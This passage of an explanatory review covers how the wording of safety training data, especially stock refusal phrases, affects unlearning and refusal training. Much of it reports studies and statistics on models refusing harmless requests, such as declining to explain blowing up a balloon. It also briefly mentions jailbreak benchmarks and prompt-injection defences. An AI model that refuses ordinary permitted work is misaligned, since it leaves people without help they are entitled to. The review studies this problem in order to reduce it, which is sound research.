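# How the wording of safety training examples changes what language models learn to avoid

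## Safety training examples and how their collateral effects are measured

Large language models generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and they acquire most of their knowledge from enormous collections of writing. Some of that writing contains material that developers do not want a public product to pass on, such as instructions for attacks or facts about private people. In safety training, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples that show what it should forget, refuse or value. Some developers also steer the model while it runs, by adding to its internal activity a direction computed from paired texts. Both methods require examples written by a person or, quite often, another language model, and the writer makes many choices of wording that have nothing to do with safety.

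A *collateral effect* is a change in behaviour or knowledge that a safety intervention causes outside its intended target. For example, in *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, where to buy a can of coke, and it answered as if the question were a request for illegal drugs.

Some researchers attribute such damage to repeated phrases in the examples, which they argue teach a model to react to surface cues. Others emphasize whether the examples give reasons, or argue that wording matters less than the harmless data in the training mix and what the model had already learned. These explanations are compatible, and testing each one separately requires *ablations*, experiments that change or remove one factor and hold the rest fixed.

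### Four kinds of example

An *unlearning* method removes knowledge from a model after training, and a *forget set* is the collection of texts that defines what to remove. For *TOFU*, a widely used artificial dataset, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the model GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. The researchers then trained other models on this data, so it was the only source of the knowledge they later tried to remove. The answer to a question about one invented author's genre is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If this pair belongs to the forget set, unlearning should leave the model as if it had never been trained on anything about her. The name and the genre are the example's *keyword tokens*, the words that carry the specific information (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The words between them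 are *template tokens*, which would fit any author. A *retain set* contains examples of what the model should still know, in this case the questions and answers about the other authors.

A *refusal dataset* pairs harmful requests with responses that decline them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide these responses into two parts, a *refusal statement* and a *rationale*. When a request in their data asks for ways to make counterfeit money, a typical response opens with a refusal statement, which is a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". It then gives the rationale that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties. Training on these examples targets the model's behavior, and the model may still know the information it withholds.

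Constitutional training data are based on a *constitution*, a written statement of the values and conduct a developer wants from its model. An invented example reads, "A user asked the assistant to praise her business plan. The assistant pointed out that the plan left out the rent, because false praise would have cost her money." The data can be conversations or generated documents such as articles, stories and reports. Training on generated documents is called *synthetic document training*. Developers want the model to learn a general disposition that holds in situations no example mentions. They sometimes add an instruction to the examples, such as an *inoculation prompt*, which asks for an unwanted trait during training so that the trait is less likely to appear when the prompt is absent.

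A *contrast pair* is two texts that should differ in only one property. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) paired "You are a novice at penetration testing" with "You are an expert at penetration testing", where penetration testing means authorised attacks on computer systems. Each sentence produces activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it reads the text. Subtracting the expert sentence's activations from the novice sentence's gives a direction from expertise towards ignorance. Li and colleagues used such directions as training targets. Other researchers add a similar direction to the activations while the model runs and call it a *steering vector*.

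### From next-token training to unlearning

Refusal data and constitutional documents usually enter the model through the same objective as ordinary text. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, Maini and colleagues write the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ as

$$\ell(q,a;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

Training lowers this number by raising the probability of each token given everything before it. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1, and a token with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.7. The formula does not weight tokens by importance, so in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, "predominantly" counts as much as "Historical", although only "Historical" helps to answer the question.

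Unlearning adds a second term. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general form, with $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big].$$

The forget loss worsens the model on the first set while the retain loss holds its performance on the second. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss:

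- *Gradient ascent* raises the ordinary loss on the forget set, and in its basic form has no retain term. Because that loss can rise without limit, the method can go on "improving" by wrecking the model. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes over the data, even in variants that used a retain set.
- *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced as a repair for this collapse, compares the probability of a forget-set answer with its probability under the original model. If $r$ is that ratio, the loss that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) sets out is equivalent to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. It cannot fall below zero. At the start, with $r=1$, an update matches gradient ascent; as $r$ shrinks, the updates fade.
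- *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues described in an early form under the name CUT, works on activations. It pushes the activations on forget texts in a chosen direction and penalises any movement of the activations on retain texts.

All of these methods rely on the forget set to define what to remove. Li and colleagues warn that if the set misspecifies the domain, training will delete too little or too much.

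### One fact, three rewordings

Three properties of wording recur in the experiments, and different versions of one fact can illustrate all three. The shortest version is "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction."

*Verbosity* is how much text an example has beyond the part that contains its target. A verbose version might read: "Readers who take an interest in the kinds of books that authors choose to write may like to know that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction." The fact is the same, but most of the tokens in the loss are now unrelated to it.

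*Boilerplate* is wording that many examples in a dataset repeat nearly unchanged. In "The following is a fact about an author: Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction", the words before the colon are boilerplate if hundreds of other examples open with them. A reader can't identify boilerplate from a single example because it is a property of the dataset.

*Paraphrase diversity* is the number of differently worded versions of the same content in a dataset. Adding both "Historical fiction is Carmen Montenegro's genre" and "The novels of Carmen Montenegro are set in the past" raises it, and researchers can measure it with text similarity scores.

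The properties are easy to confuse. Adding a stock opening to an example increases its verbosity as well as its boilerplate. A dataset with ten paraphrases of every fact may still begin all ten with the same phrase. If an ablation varies several properties at once, researchers cannot tell which one caused the harm.

### Shortcut learning

Wording can change what a model learns because training data often fit more than one rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned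 to use position and ignore shape. They define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that succeeds on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can learn to react to their wording instead of their intent. Suppose a dataset holds 500 harmful requests, each beginning "Give me step-by-step instructions", and 500 harmless ones that never use the phrase. A model could learn to refuse when the intent is harmful, or it could learn to refuse when the phrase appears. If both rules produce the same predictions on all 1,000 examples, they have the same loss, and nothing in the data favours the first. The rules differ only on harmless requests that contain the phrase, such as one for instructions on baking bread, and harmful requests that don't, and the dataset has neither. More data of the same kind does not help. Geirhos and colleagues point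 out that very large datasets still contain opportunities for shortcuts because the correlations remain.

When different features of a prompt would lower the loss equally well, a model may learn whichever is easiest. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide a prompt into its intent and its incidental features, and suggest that models learn the incidental features first because they are simpler. They followed one run of reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe answers instead of training on fixed target texts. During the first 40 steps, the model's safety came to depend more on the formatting around the request. Over the next 60, that dependence shrank but refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a shift towards relying on sensitive words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum, so little signal remained to teach anything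 subtler. The curves are consistent with this account but don't prove it, and Liu and colleagues present the underlying theory as a heuristic.

The incidental feature can also be ordinary wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) deletes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and treats what remains, which may be as bland as a request for a list, as a possible cue for refusal.

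### Measuring refusals

A test of refusal training needs harmful prompts, to see whether the training worked, and *pseudo-harmful prompts*, which are harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Refusing a pseudo-harmful prompt is called a *false refusal*. The harmful prompts often come from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. Most of the pseudo-harmful prompts come from three benchmarks.

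XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. Some use double meanings or figures of speech ("kill time"), and others involve a harmless target or setting, such as stealing a car in a video game. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts with minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OKTest. The researchers collected more than a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions around them and checked the results by hand, which left 300 test questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests and reworded each into five milder ones, and three other models removed those that were still harmful by majority vote. The benchmark has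 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus 600 toxic prompts as a check.

A model's measured refusal rate depends heavily on the benchmark. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 5% of the safe XSTest prompts, 25% of OKTest and 67% of OR-Bench, as well as 99% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. None of these figures shows how often the model refuses safe requests in ordinary use. OR-Bench was designed to provoke refusals, and Cui and colleagues note that XSTest had become easy for newer models by 2024. The figures are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts.

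Measured refusal rates also depend on how responses are scored. Röttger and colleagues read every response by hand and found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A program that searched for stock phrases counted 48.4% as refusals, and GPT-4 as a judge counted 36% in all. The phrase search also wrongly counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". Phrase searches are especially problematic for research on wording, because a model that has learned to decline without a stock phrase can look compliant. Kim and Kim therefore used a language model as judge, had people check its verdicts, and did not count partial or overly cautious answers as compliance.

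### Measuring forgetting and lost ability

TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning, gives a model two scores. *Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model resembles one that was never trained on the forget set. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the right one. They use a paraphrase of the right answer, because training on one phrasing inflates the probability of that phrasing. A statistical test compares these ratios between the two models, and a high p-value means the test found no significant difference. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so it is near zero if any one of them is. None of the early methods reached a p-value of 0.05 when forgetting 1% of the data,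 and on larger forget sets the runs with high forget quality left models unusable.

Li and colleagues' WMDP benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with roughly 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Removing that knowledge should lower a model's score towards 25%, the score expected from guessing. To check what else the model has lost, researchers add tests of general ability such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). With CUT, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge, dropped sharply.

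A single ability test can also miss damage that another test detects. Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to a Mistral model, using a cybersecurity forget set that earlier researchers had scraped from the web and filtered. The model's MMLU score stayed at about 60%, but its GSM8K score fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. With the forget set that WMDP's experts had curated, RMU removed more hazardous knowledge and left the GSM8K score at 48.2%.

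*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measures collateral damage more finely. It uses 100 forget sets made from Wikipedia passages and records the rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on the forget set itself, on other passages in the same domain, and on passages in unrelated domains. Gradient ascent on one Llama model multiplied perplexity by an average of 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4 respectively. The paper's *collateral damage ratio* divides the logarithm of the rise on other text by the logarithm of the rise on the forget set, so 0 means that only the forget set was damaged and 1 means that other text was damaged equally. The averages above give ratios of about 0.8 for the same domain and 0.5 for unrelated ones. Perplexity is only a proxy for knowledge, but the same model's accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz fell in the same order, by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

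### Reading target and collateral effects together

Suppose a developer words one refusal dataset in four ways and tests the resulting models. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Complies with harmful prompts | Complies with pseudo-harmful prompts | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| Wording A | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| Wording B | 5% | 88% | 50% |
| Wording C | 20% | 92% | 50% |
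| Wording D | 3% | 90% | 12% |

If only harmful prompts are tested, wording A scores best, although a model that refused everything would score higher. If only pseudo-harmful prompts are tested, the best choice is no safety training. Wording D scores very well on both but has ruined the model's arithmetic. Refusal tests can easily miss this damage because some, such as the one by Röttger and colleagues, count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong.

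The choice between A and B depends on how much harm the answers could do. Among 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 pseudo-harmful, A prevents three more harmful answers than B but turns away 480 more harmless users. Those extra refusals may be justified if the three answers concern pathogens but not if they concern pranks. Röttger and colleagues likewise think some false refusals are tolerable when they bring a large gain in safety.

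Combining the measures into a single score still requires this judgement. Kim and Kim report F1, which balances the share of harmless prompts a model answers against the share of its answers that go to harmless prompts. With equal numbers of both prompt types, the untrained model in the table scores 0.75 and wording A scores 0.56, even though the untrained model helps with most harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues make a similar judgement by giving equal weight to the percentage loss of target knowledge and the percentage change in general ability when they average the two.

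A model trained on wording C produces fewer false refusals than one trained on B, but it also complies with four times as many harmful requests. The drop in false refusals doesn't show that C's phrasing taught the model a better distinction, because a developer could get a similar result by training on wording A for a shorter time. Cui and colleagues found this trade-off across 32 existing models, where the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Fewer false refusals count as evidence for a wording only if compliance with harmful prompts has stayed about the same.

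## The case that repeated phrases teach models to react to surface cues

Refusals in safety datasets tend to start the same way. In Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public refusal dataset, 1,922 of 2,163 responses open with a stock refusal and then explain it. A model trained on such data learns which words to begin with as well as which requests to decline. According to the first explanation of collateral effects, the fixed opening makes refusal too easy to learn. Because the words are the same whatever the user asked, the model only has to learn when to produce them, and it can do that by reacting to an alarming word like "kill". Kim and Kim tested this idea by rewording the responses and leaving the requests unchanged, and their results are the best evidence for it.

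### One set of requests, several kinds of response

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B and one model each from the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They chose the base versions, which have had no training as assistants, so that earlier refusal training could not interfere. Each model trained on 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. A larger model first put the responses to the harmful requests into a common format, with one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then made the variants by moving or deleting parts, and was told to keep the original wording where possible.

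Some variants contain only the statement or only the rationale, and others place the statement in the middle or at the end. Kim and Kim also edited the rationales themselves. A request-specific rationale names the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), while a generic one uses a phrase like "this kind of behavior" instead. The table shows how often the resulting Llama models complied with pseudo-harmful prompts (XSTest-Safe and OKTest) and harmful ones (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 malicious instructions). A higher rate is better for pseudo-harmful prompts and worse for harmful ones.

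| Safety responses in training | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rationale, then statement | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rationale only, generic | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
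| Rationale only, request-specific | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Removing the stock refusal statement from each training response, leaving only the rationale, raised one model's compliance on XSTest-Safe from 0.39 to 0.71. The other three models gained between 0.24 and 0.28. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both the refusal statement and the rationale apologised and declined to explain anything that might cause harm, while the one trained on the rationale alone gave instructions. Naming the act in the rationale helped further in all four models. But the Llama model trained on refusal statements followed by rationales did worse on harmless prompts than the one trained on refusal statements alone.

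The gain came with a small rise in harmful compliance, from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, but two other results make it unlikely that the model was simply refusing less across the board. With generic rationales, Llama answered 66% of XSTest-Safe, while its harmful compliance was about the same as with the full responses. When Kim and Kim increased the safety data to 2,048 examples, the rationale-only model complied with 2% of AdvBench and none of MaliciousInstruct but still answered 70% of XSTest-Safe, compared with 35% for the model trained on full responses.

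Kim and Kim also tested the models on four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Average harmful compliance was 0.20 for the Llama model trained only on rationales and 0.21 for the one trained on both parts. The other models showed the same 0.01 difference in the same direction. The models trained only on statements did worse on these benchmarks in three of the four families.

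General ability is harder to judge. Kim and Kim call the differences negligible, which is fair for the averages over six tests but less so for individual tests. On the mathematics test GSM8K, Qwen scored 81.9% after training on statements alone, 76.1% after training on both parts and 69.2% after training on rationales alone. Gemma's score instead rose from 58.5% with both parts to 65.0% with rationales alone. Opposite changes of this size may be noise from short training runs, but a developer who cares about mathematics would want to repeat the comparison before dropping the statements.

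### Why the first words matter so much

All four models answered more XSTest-Safe prompts when the statement came later in the response. Qwen's rate rose from 0.37 with the statement at the start to 0.61 with it at the end. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) had already described a "refusal position bias" in safety data. Words such as "Sorry" almost always come within the first few tokens of a safe response, so the model must decide whether to refuse based on the request alone. That paper addressed the opposite failure, in which a model can't stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Kim and Kim's results show that the same bias also leads models to refuse harmless requests.

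A little calculus shows why identical openings could have an outsized effect. A model computes a score for each possible next token $v$ by multiplying its final activation $h$ by a vector $w_v$ that belongs to that token, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the training response begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_r.$$

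Training moves activations against this gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If all 256 refusals begin with "I", $w_r$ is the same vector every time and the updates reinforce one another. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) makes this argument and conjectures that the accumulated updates contribute to the single internal direction that other researchers have found to control refusal. The paper measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its *stable rank*, which is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors are spread. For the first-token targets, stable rank equals the number of examples divided by the count of the most common opening. It is 1 if all 256 refusals share an opening, and 16 if sixteen openings appear sixteen times each.

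This accounts for a strong shared tendency to produce the opening, but not for which requests set it off. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Kim found a similar effect without training. They gave the base models a few worked examples in the prompt and varied only the form of the refusals in the safety examples. Llama complied with 52% of XSTest-Safe requests when the refusals contained both parts and 81% when they contained only rationales. Part of the effect must therefore come from a model's tendency to continue patterns in its prompt.

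Kim and Kim first measured the entropy of the first token of the response, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. On AdvBench prompts, the Llama model trained on both parts had a mean entropy of 0.04. On a single prompt, that value means one token has more than 99% of the probability. The rationale-only model averaged 1.11, about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens. The means were 0.25 and 0.84 on the pseudo-harmful prompts of XSTest-Safe, and much closer on ordinary instructions, at 0.62 and 0.76. Stock refusals therefore made the opening nearly automatic for prompts that are or look dangerous. Training on one opening should have this effect, and the result doesn't show which features of the prompts the models were responding to.

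To answer that question, Kim and Kim ran a second test. They blanked out one token of the prompt at a time, measured how much the first-token entropy changed, and classified the most influential tokens by hand. The main influence was a meaningful word in 78 of 79 XSTest-Safe prompts for the rationale-only model, but in only 7 for the model trained on both parts. For that second model, the main influence was a risky word such as "kill" in 48 prompts and a token with no useful content in 24. The results on OKTest were nearly the same.

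This contrast may exaggerate the difference between the models. After training with stock refusals, the first token determines whether the model refuses or answers. In a rationale-only model, the first token is often the beginning of a sentence about the subject, so it depends on the words that name the subject. The test also measures a change in certainty, and blanking out "kill" could make a model less certain without making it answer.

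### A neutral phrase and fifteen varied refusals

If repetition causes the harm, repeating a phrase unrelated to safety should cause it too. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale and retrained the models. Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe fell from 0.71 to 0.44, close to the 0.39 it scored after training on full refusals. The phrase reproduced 84% of the drop caused by full refusals in Llama, 77% in Mistral, 71% in Gemma and 39% in Qwen. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the phrase thanked them for asking and recommended calling a plumber, while the model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

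This result is the hardest to explain in other ways, because the safety examples kept their rationales word for word and the added phrase, "Thank you for asking!", expresses no refusal. Assuming that the 1,024 ordinary answers did not include the phrase, every training response that began with it went on to decline, so a model that starts with it is likely to continue with a warning. On this reading, any fixed opening that only the safety examples share would cause the problem, whether or not it is an apology.

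If models learn to react to repeated phrases, varying the wording should reduce unnecessary refusals. Kim and Kim replaced the original refusal statements with 15 in different tones, from "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request" to "That's not something I can provide guidance on". Llama's compliance rate on XSTest-Safe rose from 0.39 to 0.55, half the gain from dropping the statement altogether, and its compliance with harmful requests did not change.

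The case for varied refusals is much weaker in the other models, and only Llama offers clear evidence that variety by itself makes refusals more precise. Mistral's rate rose from 0.49 to 0.63, but its compliance also rose from 1% to 10% on AdvBench and from 0% to 9% on MaliciousInstruct, so some of the improvement probably comes from weaker refusal training. Qwen's rate rose by 0.06. Gemma only got worse, since its rate stayed at 0.44 while its compliance with AdvBench rose from 1% to 6%.

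The modest benefit only partly fits the gradient argument. With fifteen statements across 256 examples, each statement still appears about 17 times, always at the start of the response. The statements also share a meaning, and a model can learn to produce some form of refusal when it sees a risky word, just as it can learn to produce one exact sentence.

### Refusals tied to a single word

The most direct test of surface cues used five risky words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word Kim and Kim made a dataset in which only the responses to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256, began with a refusal statement. All other responses were rationales. They then tested each model on 50 harmless queries per word. These are the results for Llama:

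| Queries containing | No refusal statements | Statements tied to this word | Statements tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80–0.86 |
| kill | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80–0.86 |
| money | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| steal | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64–0.70 |
| shoot | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.88–0.90 |

The five datasets contain the same requests and about the same number of refusal statements, so differences between them must come mainly from where the statements appear. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, compliance on a word's queries was lowest when the statements were paired with that word, and in the other two it was tied for lowest. Models evidently learn to associate refusal statements with the vocabulary of the requests those statements answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* starts from such cues in the requests.

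"Money" queries are an exception. Llama's compliance on them fell from 0.60 to 0.42 when the refusal statements were tied to any other word, and only slightly further, to 0.36, when they were tied to "money". Out of 50 queries, that is nine fewer answered in the first case and another three fewer in the second. A low starting point does not explain the drop, because compliance on "steal" queries began nearly as low and held steady. In Gemma and Qwen, every variant also reduced compliance on "money" queries, and compliance often dropped for other untargeted words too. Stock refusals thus seem to have two effects, one tied to particular words and another that makes the model more cautious in general. The surface-cue explanation predicts the first effect but does little to explain the second.

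### Length, form and the judge

Besides reducing repetition, deleting the refusal statement changes the response's length, how much of it is explanation, and whether it looks like a refusal. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

The rationale-only models might have done better because they had more text to learn from, since rationales averaged 361 characters and statement-only responses 89. Kim and Kim tested this by keeping only the first sentence of each rationale, which cut the average to 98 characters. Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe was then 0.74, compared with 0.71 for full rationales and 0.48 for statements of similar length. The other three models also stayed far above their statement-only versions, with rates of about 0.7. Responses with both a statement and a rationale were the longest, yet they gave some of the worst results.

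They also added "Let's think step by step." to every test prompt to check whether an instruction to reason would make up for the wording of the training data. Llama's rates were almost exactly the same as before, at 0.41 with both parts, 0.47 with statements only and 0.72 with rationales only. But the instruction came after training, so this test doesn't show whether the rationale-only models did better because they practiced giving reasons during training.

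The form of the refusal would remain a problem even if every refusal statement in the dataset were unique. A rationale-only response to a question about explosives gives information about danger and the law, so it begins like an ordinary answer. A model that has learned to begin this way can go on to give a real answer if the request turns out to be harmless, but a model that has started with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" has to contradict itself to do the same. This may be one reason the 15 varied statements helped so little. The neutral prefix is evidence against it as a full explanation, since thanking the user does not commit the model to anything.

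Kim and Kim's judge for pseudo-harmful prompts counted a response as a refusal if it included any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it went on to provide what the user wanted. One response apologised for having no physical abilities, then gave tips on shooting a goal in football, and was counted as a refusal. Because the rule penalises the kind of phrases that stock refusals teach models to add, 0.39 probably understates how many users would have got some useful help.

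Human raters mostly agreed with the judge, but all 550 answers they rated came from the rationale-only Llama model. On those answers, the XSTest-Safe score was 0.71 under the strict rule and 0.81 under a looser one. Nobody knows how much the looser rule would raise the score of the model trained on both parts. A second judge, GPT-5.1, gave nearly the same results (0.38 with both parts and 0.70 with rationales only), but it followed the same strict protocol.

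The effect holds across model sizes. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 50% of XSTest-Safe prompts after training on both parts and 75% after training on rationales alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates were 42% and 79%. Two small models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, showed gaps of about 20 and 25 percentage points.

Training on bare refusals gave much worse results as the number of safety examples grew from 256 to 2,048. Llama's rate after statement-only training fell from 0.48 to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.16, while its rate after rationale-only training barely changed. This is what we would expect if each repetition strengthens a shortcut. However, Qwen's rationale-only rate fell from 0.65 to 0.54, so rationales do not protect every model from the effects of large amounts of safety data.

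Developers can also try to correct false refusals after training. Kim and Kim applied two published methods that adjust a model as it runs. The methods raised the score of the Llama model trained on both parts to 0.50 and 0.52, still well below the rationale-only model's score without correction.

These results come from brief training of base models, and commercial pipelines are far longer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 85% of the harmless prompts in XSTest-Safe, more than any of Kim and Kim's Llama variants. It also complied with 7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 4% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Meta has not published its training data, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the company avoided stock refusals or overcame their effects in some other way.

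### Grammar and other cues in training data

Models trained on quite different data also respond to surface patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 facts. They gave each subject area its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and kept the wording neutral so that only the grammar distinguished one area from another. The models then completed facts correctly 92 to 94% of the time in the area's own template and 40 to 51% of the time in another area's template. When the researchers replaced key words with antonyms but kept the grammar, accuracy stayed at 90% or more, even though the meaning had changed.

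The dependence persisted in larger models and in models that had already had instruction training. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, though they could not confirm what that model had trained on. In a case study, the grammar of a request affected whether models refused it. They recommend varying syntax within each subject area. This is stricter than requiring variety overall, because a dataset could contain dozens of templates and still pair each one with a single topic.

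Requests in safety data also have a grammatical bias. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, examined three public collections used to turn base models into assistants and found that 59 to 87% of the prompts they classified were commands, depending on the collection and stage of training. Sixteen models refused harmful requests less reliably when the requests took a different grammatical form. The models' internal activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every form, so the weakness is in how the models use that information to produce a refusal. One small model refused harmful requests most reliably in two grammatical forms, and it also wrongly refused the most harmless requests in those forms.

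Klerings and colleagues then trained a Llama base model with safety prompts in many grammatical forms instead of only commands. The model refused far more reliably for most of the other forms, and its general ability did not suffer. But the share of harmful commands that got through in at least one of ten attempts rose from 0 to 23%. The researchers think this happened because fewer safety examples were phrased as commands, while the rest of the training data still consisted largely of commands for the model to follow. Like Mistral's results with varied refusals, this suggests that spreading a fixed number of examples over more wordings can leave too few examples of each.

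Such cues also cause false refusals after security training. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Inserting a single word common in attack examples into harmless prompts raised false refusals by up to 50%, while unrelated technical words of similar length had no such effect. The trained models also reacted to position, refusing up to 90% of harmless questions that came second in a prompt, compared with less than 10% before defence training.

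In models that handle images as well as text, *Safety Mirage* (2025) traces both missed refusals and excessive caution to the opening words of questions in the training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that safety classifiers trained on stock refusals tend to treat the refusal phrase itself as a sign that a response is safe. They report that this tendency is much weaker in classifiers trained on more varied safe responses.

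These studies make it very plausible that a model would pick up on boilerplate in refusals. But most of them concern regularities in the model's input, and only Feng and colleagues deal with stock refusal phrases. The evidence that such phrases cause false refusals still comes mainly from Kim and Kim.

### When a fixed formula does little harm

Some developers have used a fixed opening on purpose. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts one special marker at the start of every refusal in the training data and another at the start of every ordinary answer. As with stock refusals, the model concentrates its choice in the first token, but the developer can set how probable the refusal marker must be before the model declines. This makes the model more or less cautious without retraining. Changing the threshold does not by itself teach the model to distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person,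 so a model that relies on the word "kill" will continue to do so.

*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most important contrary result. The researchers fine-tuned 15 base models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. The safety responses all ended in a standardised refusal, which stood alone in one version and followed a short reflection on the request in the other. For Llama-2-70B, reflections written by GPT-4 raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 0.64 to 0.96. Harmful compliance stayed at 0.00 on XSTest's unsafe prompts and 0.01 on MaliciousInstruct. In a smaller Llama model, false refusals declined steadily as a larger share of the safety examples included reflections.

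A boilerplate refusal therefore need not produce many false refusals if the model first writes something about the request. This agrees with Kim and Kim's finding on position, and it limits the case against repeated phrases to those at the start of a response. Si and colleagues changed the order of the response and added an explanation at the same time, so the result also fits the view that reasons matter more than phrasing.

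The two studies' results are hard to compare directly because they used different models, proportions of safety data and ways of detecting refusals, and only Kim and Kim tested a version with the reflection but without the formula. Under their strict judge, their four models still scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower on XSTest-Safe with the refusal statement moved to the end than with the rationale alone.

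## The case that stated reasons matter more than phrasing

An early assistant built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, often met sensitive questions with "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasion. To get rid of these stock refusals, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a replacement to discuss a harmful request and explain its objection to it. Researchers at the company have since argued that a model often learns more from the reasons in an example than from the behaviour shown, which would make exact phrasing a minor matter.

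### Constitutional AI and its stock phrases

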